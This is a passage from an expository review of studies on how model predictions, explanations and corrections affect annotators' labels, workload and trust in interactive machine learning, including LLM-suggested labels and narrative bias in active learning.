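| Model | What annotators saw | Trust in the model | Satisfaction with the task | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Profile | 3.14 | 4.23 | 2.08 |
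| Early | Profile and prediction | 3.83 | 3.69 | 2.71 |
| Early | Profile, prediction and explanation | 2.42 | 3.31 | 3.00 |
| Late | Profile | 3.00 | 4.18 | 2.25 |
| Late | Profile and prediction | 2.71 | 3.63 | 2.67 |
| Late | Profile, prediction and explanation | 2.99 | 3.35 | 3.14 |

With the early model, workload was 2.08 in the profile group and 3.00 in the explanation group. Workload in the group that saw only the prediction was 0.63 higher than in the profile group, about two thirds of the 0.92 difference. Extra questions may explain part of the difference, since both groups that saw predictions could write a comment on their judgement and the explanation group was also asked for a rating.

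The increase in workload was statistically significant only for people with some AI experience. Ghai and colleagues suggest that these participants examined the explanations more carefully. If so, the higher workload is partly a good sign, because annotators who ignore the explanations have less to do. Explanations also lowered satisfaction, but only among people who reported little enjoyment of complex thinking (low "need for cognition").

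Trust rose with model quality only in the group that saw explanations, from 2.42 for the early model to 2.99 for the late one. It barely changed among people who saw only profiles, and it was lower for the late model among those who saw predictions. Ghai and colleagues conclude that explanations help people calibrate their trust to the model's quality. The three groups trusted the late model about equally, so the explanations mainly made people more wary of the early one. This could help annotators decide when a model is ready and they can stop labelling.

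### What annotators said about the explanations

The explanation group rated explanations significantly higher when the prediction was right than when it was wrong. This is partly because people who think a prediction is wrong tend to dislike the reasons for it, so a more useful test is whether ratings provide information that the label doesn't. There was weak evidence that participants who rejected a prediction rated its explanation higher if the prediction was actually right. The system could therefore treat a fairly good rating alongside a rejection as a sign that the annotator may be mistaken.

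When participants accepted a prediction, their ratings did not distinguish right predictions from wrong ones, so the ratings would not have revealed the labels that anchoring had made wrong.

Participants also wrote 258 comments in 480 trials. Ghai and colleagues judged 45% of these unusable, for example because they merely agreed or disagreed with the model. The other 142 fell into six types:

| Type of comment | Number | Example or description |
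|---|---|---|
| Change how much a feature counts | 81 | "Too much weight put into being married" |
| Remove or add a feature, or reverse its direction | 28 | "how is divorce a positive thing" |
| Rank or compare features | 12 | Occupation should count more than marital status |
| Consider features together | 10 | Working hours matter less in farming |
| Question how the model reaches its decision | 6 | All the features point to a high income, but the prediction is low |
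| Point out changes in the explanation | 5 | The weights keep jumping for the same job |

People mostly wanted a feature to count somewhat more or less, and they typically mentioned only one feature at a time. Most interactive methods use a different kind of feedback. In Teso and Kersting's CAIPI, for example, annotators mark a feature as irrelevant. This correction belongs to the second type, and it would account for under 6% of the trials even if every comment of that type asked for a removal. CAIPI cannot express "somewhat less", so a system that accepted only its kind of correction would either lose comments asking for an adjustment or turn them into something stronger than the annotator meant.

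The explanations broadened what people commented on. Those who saw only predictions wrote mostly about the person's job, while those who saw the explanation chart discussed many features. But the model learned only from the labels, so the experiment did not test whether following any of the comments would have improved it.

### How much twelve people per group can show

The average results are easier to trust than those about particular kinds of people. Ghai and colleagues tested whether the effect of each display depended on the learning stage, task knowledge, AI experience or need for cognition. These four factors, two comparisons between groups and 11 outcomes give roughly 88 possible interactions. If none were real, about four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Seven passed, with *p*-values between 0.01 and 0.05. The researchers also removed non-significant interactions from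 each analysis step by step, which tends to make the remaining ones look stronger.

Only 11 of the 36 participants, or about four per group, reported no knowledge of AI, so the finding that workload increased only for experienced people depends on very few answers. Dividing each group by task knowledge leaves about six people on each side.

The trust result deserves somewhat more confidence because Ghai and colleagues had predicted it. The task knowledge result contradicted their prediction, so it is best treated as a plausible hypothesis to test in a larger experiment. The models improved equally, but this is also weak evidence that anchoring is harmless, because the study had too few participants to detect a modest difference.

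### Suggested labels from language models

Language models can suggest labels for almost any text, and annotators now often review these suggestions instead of labelling from scratch. Most recent experiments on this practice are larger than Ghai and colleagues' study, but few separate the effect of showing annotators an explanation from the effect of showing them a suggested label.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested suggested tags that came without reasons. In their study, 410 crowd workers tagged quotes from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Some saw tags from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, models from 2023 and 2024, and others saw none. In the main dataset, people took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's. They spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions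 were, but the results showed no sign of the expected time saving. People with suggestions still felt more confident.

They also followed the suggestions closely. Without help, a majority of annotators chose only 40% of the tags that GPT-4 would have suggested. When they saw its suggestions, they chose 81% to 87%. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. A team that evaluated GPT-4 against the assisted labels would therefore greatly overestimate how well it matches the judgement of people working alone. The task is subjective, so the suggestions may have improved some labels, but the experiment cannot show which.

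Several annotators may also accept the same wrong suggestion, which makes agreement between them a poor guide to label quality, and a majority vote cannot correct the mistakes they share.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied what makes people correct a suggestion. They showed 2,784 crowd workers tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had planted the errors. Some participants only had to say whether the figure was wrong, while others also had to enter the right one.

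People who had to enter the right figure were more reluctant to flag errors, accepting more wrong suggestions but rejecting fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. People could become similarly reluctant if they have to give an interactive learner the right reason instead of only marking the wrong one. That reluctance might be useful when wrong reasons are rare.

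The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. People who had expressed scepticism about AI a week earlier were more accurate than those who viewed it favourably, catching more errors but also rejecting more correct figures. A bonus for the best performers made no difference, and neither did making the first three suggestions all right or all wrong. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of suggestions or explanations, because every participant saw suggestions without explanations.

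### Adding the model's reasons

In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (Islam and Goldwasser, 2025), nine annotators checked GPT-4o's labels for the moral arguments in 150 tweets about vaccination. Reported accuracy was 90.8% when they saw the model's reasons and 64.8% when they did not. The study had no independent standard, so "accuracy" here is essentially the share of the model's labels that most annotators accepted. Seeing the reasons made people accept many more labels, perhaps because the reasons clarified a difficult text or because they were persuasive.

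Explanations could persuade annotators to accept a model's label, because a model can invent support for it. One tweet said only that the Pentagon would require vaccination for all troops. GPT-4o classified it as an appeal to authority, with the explanation that the Pentagon was protecting the soldiers' health, which the tweet did not mention. Islam and Goldwasser give this as an example of bias in the model's reasons.

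All nine annotators said that the explanations reduced their mental load, and eight rated the task with help as "easy". These ratings seem to contradict Ghai and colleagues' results, but they do not show what the reasons alone contributed, because the annotators were comparing a task with suggested labels and reasons to one with neither. Checking a proposed answer may feel easier than choosing among moral categories and identifying who did what to whom.

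Explanations had a less favourable effect in *Prompting in the Dark*, by He, Naphade and Huang (2025). Twenty people wrote instructions for GPT-4o to label the sentiment of tweets, looked at the results and revised their instructions at least four times. They then labelled 50 tweets themselves, and the researchers used those labels to score every version of the instructions. The instructions improved for 7 of the 12 people who did not see the model's explanations, but for only 2 of the 8 who did. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

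The comparison only partly isolates the effect of explanations. Two people assigned to see explanations turned them off, and the researchers moved these two to the other group, so assignment was no longer fully random. The explanation group also had a higher score with its first instructions (59% against 51%), which left it less room to improve.

He and colleagues attribute this head start to chance, because participants wrote their first instructions before seeing any explanations. However, the instructions were scored against labels that participants gave at the end. If the explanations had moved those labels closer to the model's, even the first instructions would score better. Labels in the explanation group did agree more with one another (an average kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.19), which fits this interpretation and the researchers' view that the model influenced its users more than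 they influenced it.

### Reasons without a change of answer

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of a reason by keeping the answer the same and changing only the argument. They used common-sense questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. People rated how plausible one answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading a reason written by GPT-4o for it, against it, or both. The researchers collected 3,000 ratings and took the ratings made without reasons from earlier research.

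| Reason shown | Social questions: right answer | Wrong answer | Difference | General questions: right answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

People rated wrong answers as more plausible when they saw reasons for them, and right answers as much less plausible when they saw reasons against them. Every kind of reason narrowed the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers. Even a reason for a right answer lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt that it is obvious.

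The ratings made without any reasons come from a separate study, so other differences between the two groups of raters could explain part of the difference. The comparison between reasons for and reasons against avoids this problem, and those ratings differ by 0.6 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale. The raters were judging everyday common sense, so a persuasive argument can evidently sway people even when they know the subject.

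In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of the reasoning instead. They showed each of 800 crowd workers one moral scenario with a picture, a model's verdict and its step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning was either sound or contained a planted error. Participants said whether they saw an error and rated their agreement with the verdict from 1 to 7. The last column of the table gives sensitivity, calculated using the false alarms on sound reasoning.

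| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | – |
| An important step missing | 39.4% | 4.00 | 0.7 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 1.5 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 1.4 |

People were much worse at noticing a missing step than a false one. This matters for correcting wrong reasons because a written explanation can omit the feature that drove the prediction without containing anything false. A confident tone reduced the odds that people reported an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone, but did not significantly change their agreement with the verdict. Everyone saw some reasoning, so the experiment isolates the effect of flaws in an explanation but not the effect of seeing an explanation at all.

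The language models that produced these suggestions and reasons mostly date from 2023 and 2024. Copying a newer model that makes fewer mistakes would lead to fewer wrong labels on average, but annotators who copied it would still miss more of its remaining errors than those who did not.

### Ways to limit anchoring

The simplest remedy is to ask for the annotator's own label before showing the model's output. Ghai and colleagues propose this, and *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which classified speakers from short texts in several languages, did so to keep the first judgement independent. The model's output still helped catch oversights. For example, it correctly marked the writer of "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as vegetarian, which annotators had missed.

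Labeling each example before seeing the model's output suits explanatory interactive learning well. On Decoy-MNIST, an annotator can label an image a 7, then view the prediction and saliency map and mark the decoy square as irrelevant. The label stays independent of the model's output, and the annotator can still spot a right prediction made for the wrong reason. However, the annotator has to label every example from scratch, so the project loses any time it hoped to save by asking people only to confirm predictions.

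Ghai and colleagues also suggest partial explanations that withhold the model's answer, such as a few important features. Their chart would have to omit both the prediction and the red and green colours of the bars, which largely reveal it. Without the colours, annotators could not see, or object, that the model counts divorce in favour of a high income. They could still say that a feature is irrelevant, so partial explanations would work better for that kind of correction than for the adjustments most participants wanted to make.

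To reduce workload, they recommend starting with a simple explanation and adding detail only when the annotator needs it, since early models often have obvious faults that a simple chart would reveal. They also recommend adapting explanations to the annotator. If their result for task knowledge holds up, a project could use practice examples to decide who sees explanations while labelling. They did not test any of these remedies.

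Showing arguments for and against an answer seems less promising. In Palta and colleagues' experiment, people who read both still distinguished right answers from wrong ones less clearly than people who read neither.

Another option is to show where a model is uncertain instead of why it gave an answer. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) tested such cues with people correcting object outlines in images. The estimated improvement in overlap with the correct outlines was about 1 percentage point for people who reported a low mental load and 0.3 points for people who reported a high one. The difference between the two was not significant, and neither was the effect on editing time. Such cues direct attention to likely errors without supporting a particular answer, but they would not reveal a shortcut, because shortcuts usually make a model confident.

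Whatever a project shows its annotators, it can measure anchoring by hiding the model's output on a random share of examples and comparing how often labels match the predictions when they are hidden and when they are displayed. This needs a fair amount of data. With 240 labels in each group, as in each cell of Ghai and colleagues' experiment, a difference of less than about nine percentage points could be chance.

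## How explaining and correcting change trust in the model

An annotator's opinion of the model can influence every later answer, whereas a label copied from the model affects only one example. Seeing explanations and correcting them could both change that opinion. Researchers measure it by asking people either how much they trust the system or how often they think it is right. The two answers can differ, since someone may correctly estimate that an email filter is right 95% of the time and still refuse to let it sort emails from their boss.

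### Watching a model learn

Teso and Kersting used a questionnaire to test how seeing explanations affected 17 undergraduates on an introductory deep learning course. The students knew that a 3×3 black-and-white image should be classified as positive if both top corners were white. They watched a model learn in three sessions, each with the same five images, correct labels and predictions. The first three predictions were wrong and the last two were right. The first session had no explanations. In the second, the system highlighted the two pixels that most influenced the model's prediction, and from the fourth image on these were the top corners. In the third, the highlighted pixels never settled on the top corners.

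| Students who answered yes | No explanations | Sound explanations | Unsound explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned to classify correctly | 65% | 77% | 29% |
| The model learned the correct rule | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| I would like to test it on ten more images | 82% | 71% | 41% |

With 17 students, the rise from 35% to 65% means 11 people instead of 6. Even if five students switched to yes and nobody switched to no, an exact test would give a *p*-value of 0.06. The difference between sound and unsound explanations (11 people against 2) is significant however the individual answers changed. Teso and Kersting take the last row as a sign that students who saw unsound explanations were confident in their distrust. Some may also have been tired of seeing the same five images.

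Schramowski and colleagues redesigned the questionnaire and randomly assigned 106 people to see one kind of explanation or none. Participants saw 30 images, and the model classified the last ten perfectly in every group. In one group, the explanations eventually highlighted only the two pixels at the top right, which corresponded to the wrong rule. This highlighting was the only sign of a fault in the last ten images, yet it lowered people's trust in the model. Correct explanations may also have raised trust early on, when the model still made many mistakes.

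Wrong reasons were unusually easy to recognise in both studies, because participants knew the exact rule and could compare two pixels with it. In the census experiment by Ghai and colleagues, participants had to judge the reasons for themselves, and explanations also helped them calibrate their trust. Participants did not correct anything in either questionnaire, so their results concern only the effect of seeing explanations.

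### Correcting a face detector

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) tested how correcting a model affects people's trust in it. The researchers showed 153 crowd workers three rounds of 30 photographs in which an AI system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. They had drawn the boxes themselves and planted 18 errors, either missed faces or boxes around something else. About half of the participants only said whether each result was right. The others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and believed the system learned from this between rounds. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

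People who made corrections trusted the system less and gave lower estimates of its accuracy than people who didn't, however its accuracy changed. The researchers had expected corrections to raise trust if the system then improved and lower it if it didn't. The test statistics imply a difference of a little under half a standard deviation on both measures. Participants noticed whether the system was getting better or worse, and making corrections did not significantly affect how they rated the change.

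Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting makes errors more memorable, since people can confirm a correct box in a moment but must remove or redraw a wrong one. People may also have resented the extra work.

However, only the group that made corrections believed that the system was learning from them. The first of three experiments in Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, separates the effect of making corrections from the effect of this belief. It used the same face detector with a constant accuracy of 80%. Some of the 107 participants redrew boxes, and others only said whether the result was right. Within each group, some heard that the system would update after every round, and the others heard that researchers would check their answers later.

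What people were told about updates had no significant effect on any measure. Those who redrew boxes judged the change in the system more negatively than those who didn't, with a *p*-value just under 0.05. The difference in estimated accuracy narrowly missed significance, and the difference on the trust scale was not significant. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that correcting lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, as the 2020 experiment had found.

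This weakens the 2020 result on trust without refuting it. With 107 people, the experiment had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting an effect on trust as large as the earlier one. It is also only partly a new test, because two of its four groups are made up of participants from the 2020 study. One of these groups redrew boxes and the other did not, so differences between the old and new recruits should roughly cancel out in a comparison of redrawing with not redrawing, but not in a test of whether redrawing matters more to people who think the system is learning.

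### Why the text experiments came out differently

In the second experiment in the 2026 paper, a simple classifier labelled snippets from textbooks as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that contributed most to its choice. To create faults worth correcting, the researchers made the classifier treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as signs of history. The 144 crowd workers saw three rounds of 15 snippets, and the classifier was right 80% of the time in each round. One group believed it was only checking quality for the researchers. The other two groups believed the system was learning from their feedback. One of these corrected the predicted subject, and the other also replaced the highlighted words with its own list.

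The kind of feedback had no significant effect on estimated accuracy, trust or ratings of the highlighted words. In all three groups, people thought the system became more accurate from round to round, although it never changed. In the face experiment, where the system also didn't change, accuracy estimates fell between the first round and the last.

Everyone in the second experiment saw the snippets in the same order, so the later ones may have made the system look better. The third experiment repeated the task with 94 computer science students and balanced the order of the rounds. Again, feedback had no significant effect on any measure, and the students thought the classifier's accuracy and choice of words had improved by the last round. But the round accounted for only 4.5% of the variation in estimated accuracy, compared with 16.6% in the second experiment. The fixed order probably caused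 part of the rise in estimated accuracy in the second experiment, although the students may also have differed from the crowd workers.

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast between faces and text to subjectivity. A box around a face has one right position, so correcting it feels like fixing a faulty system's mistakes. More than one list of five words can be right, so editing the list may feel more like teaching the system one's own way of thinking.

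The evidence for this explanation is thin. Redrawing boxes significantly affected only how people rated the change in the system, and the paper doesn't report that rating for the text experiments. None of the three experiments showed a significant effect on the trust scale. A feeling of shaping the system also can't explain the rising estimates in the text experiments, because estimates also rose among people who gave no feedback.

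The tasks also differed in other ways. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control subjectivity directly, and that a box around a face is closer to being part of the answer than an explanation of it. People also redrew boxes only when the system was wrong, but they could edit the word list on any snippet, even one with the right label. If corrections lower trust by making errors memorable, this difference alone could explain why editing words did less harm. A better test would use the same snippets for everyone and tell only some participants that there is one correct list of words.

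### Explanations and corrections together

In the 2020 study *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues varied explanations and feedback independently. Participants imagined sorting their boss's emails into hockey and baseball with the help of a classifier. Depending on their group, they saw either no explanation or the three most influential words highlighted, and they either gave no feedback, confirmed or corrected the classifier's label, or named three words it should use. The first experiment used a classifier trained on 16 emails that was 76.5% accurate, and the second used one trained on 200 emails that was 94.4% accurate. Each experiment had 180 participants, about 30 per combination of explanation and feedback, and everyone reviewed 20 emails.

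The table shows how many agreed at least slightly that they would trust the classifier to sort the emails correctly.

| Classifier and display | No feedback | Feedback on labels | Feedback on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, no explanations | 57% | 73% | 77% |
| Weak, explanations | 30% | 38% | 45% |
| Strong, no explanations | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Strong, explanations | 73% | 77% | 83% |

With the weak classifier, explanations significantly lowered trust, and both kinds of feedback significantly raised it. With the strong one, the effect of feedback depended on whether people saw explanations. Only two groups differed significantly. Of the people who neither saw explanations nor gave feedback, 90% would trust the classifier, compared with 63% of those who named words without seeing its reasons. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people dislike giving detailed advice if they can't see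 why the classifier needs it.

Explanations may have lowered trust in the weak classifier partly because of how the system chose which words to highlight. It highlighted the words that best separated the two sports. With so little training, these could include words that counted towards the sport the classifier had not chosen. Such a word looks like a wrong reason for the prediction, even though it did not support it.

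The weak classifier's results seem to contradict the 2020 face experiment, in which giving feedback lowered trust, but the two studies asked different questions. Honeycutt and colleagues asked how well the system performs. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked whether people would trust the classifier with future emails, after telling those who gave feedback that it would learn from them. With the weak classifier, 76% of people who named words expected it to improve, compared with 47% of those who gave no feedback, so their trust may have included this expected improvement. Everyone in the email study also told the researchers the correct label for each email, so even people who gave no feedback had to think about the errors.

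For the weak classifier, Smith-Renner and colleagues report that naming words raised trust but lowered perceived accuracy. The evidence for this split is shaky, because more people agreed that the classifier could tell the sports apart if they had named words than if they had given no feedback (76% against 73% with explanations, and 93% against 87% without). Any drop in perceived accuracy must come from how strongly people agreed.

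Of the participants who gave the weak classifier no feedback, 53% thought it would now correctly label an email it had previously got wrong. One explained that "these programs get better as they function and learn algorithms". This belief might also explain why people in the textbook experiments saw improvement in a system that did not change, but it does not explain why estimates fell in the face experiment.

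Comparing the two classifiers shows how well trust matched quality. Among people who saw explanations, the share who trusted the strong classifier was 38 to 43 percentage points higher than the share who trusted the weak one, whether or not they gave feedback. Among people who saw no explanations, the difference was 33 points without feedback but disappeared with feedback. Slightly more people trusted the weak classifier than the strong one after correcting labels (73% against 70%) or naming words (77% against 63%). With 30 people per group, a difference of less than about 23 points could be chance, and these were separate experiments. Still, the results support showing explanations to people who are going to correct a model.

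### When the model chooses what people see

Trust can also be misplaced because, in active learning, people judge the model on examples that it selects. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, illustrate this with 941 blue points and 100 red ones on a plane. The red points form 25 small clusters, and a classifier trained on about ten examples has learned only a few of them. It labels the other clusters blue with high confidence, so it never selects points from them. Instead, it selects points at the edges of the clusters it has learned, where its predictions soon become accurate. A person who sees only these points, with the predictions and explanations, may conclude that the model is accurate everywhere.

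They call this narrative bias. A second paper from the same year, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso's *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, defines it as

$$
\text{NB} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(x_t) - R_T,
$$

where $x_t$ is the example shown in round *t*, $L_t(x_t)$ is the model's error on it at that time, and $R_T$ is the expected error of the final model on all the data. A negative value means that the examples make the model look better than it is. The simulations use F1 scores, for which higher is better, so there a positive value means that the model looks too good.

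Active learning that selected uncertain examples made the model look better than it was on the red and blue points, with a bias of 0.34. But on 12 of 15 ordinary datasets, the bias was negative and the model looked worse than it was, as expected, since uncertain examples are usually among the hardest. When the researchers planted groups of serious, confident errors in the same 15 datasets, the model looked too good on all of them.

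A shortcut that makes a model confident can stay hidden in the same way, and the annotator would then have good reason to trust a faulty model. The simulations measured only the bias from wrong predictions, because most datasets don't include correct explanations to compare with.

Popordanoska and colleagues propose showing people a short list of rules that summarises the whole model and letting them look for examples the model gets wrong. On the red and blue points, this raised the average F1 score to 0.70, compared with 0.52 for asking about uncertain examples. But people searching for mistakes will mostly see the model fail, and in the simulations the examples alone made it look almost completely wrong. The summary is meant to balance this impression, but whether it does is unknown because both papers used simulated supervisors and did not measure trust.

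### From trust to later corrections

Trust could change how readily people flag a reason without changing how well they tell sound reasons from wrong ones. The annotator in the earlier examples flags 70% of wrong reasons and 20% of sound ones. If she came to distrust the model and flagged 90% of the wrong reasons, but was no better at telling the two apart, she would also flag about 47% of the sound ones. With 5% of reasons wrong, the share of her corrections that are justified would fall from 16% to 9%. Too much trust would lead to fewer mistaken corrections but more missed faults.

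These effects could build on each other over several rounds. If correcting errors makes people distrust a model that is improving, they would flag more of its reasons even as fewer of them are wrong. If the examples the model chooses don't show its faults, people might stop correcting it too early.

None of these experiments measured that whole chain. Honeycutt and colleagues never trained a system on the feedback, and they used the accuracy of people's answers only to exclude careless participants. Smith-Renner and colleagues measured trust after people had given feedback, but did not report whether trust and feedback were related. When they later trained both classifiers on the feedback, naming words raised the weak classifier's accuracy by 9.7 percentage points and the strong one's by 1.4, while correcting labels raised them by 7.1 and 0.7. Explanations made almost no difference to these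 gains, even though they had considerably changed people's trust in the weak classifier.

People's choice of words is further evidence that stated trust is a poor guide to feedback. Among people who saw the weak classifier's explanations, 28% of the words they named were already important to the classifier, compared with 21% among people who saw no explanations. Those who saw explanations therefore followed the classifier more closely, although fewer of them trusted it (45% against 77%). With the strong classifier, the overlap was 52% with explanations and 40% without. Highlighted words may be easy to reuse whatever a person thinks of the model.

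The second blurred-face experiment by Pesenti and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of trust. The model's earlier quality made no meaningful difference to people's later corrections. The trust questionnaire showed no effect either, but the researchers consider such questionnaires less reliable than behaviour and also use people's agreement with the displayed boxes as a measure of trust. Because agreement is also part of the feedback, it cannot show whether trust changed the feedback. A direct test would randomly assign people to have their trust raised or lowered, measure trust separately from the feedback, and count the wrong and sound reasons each group flags in the same explanations.
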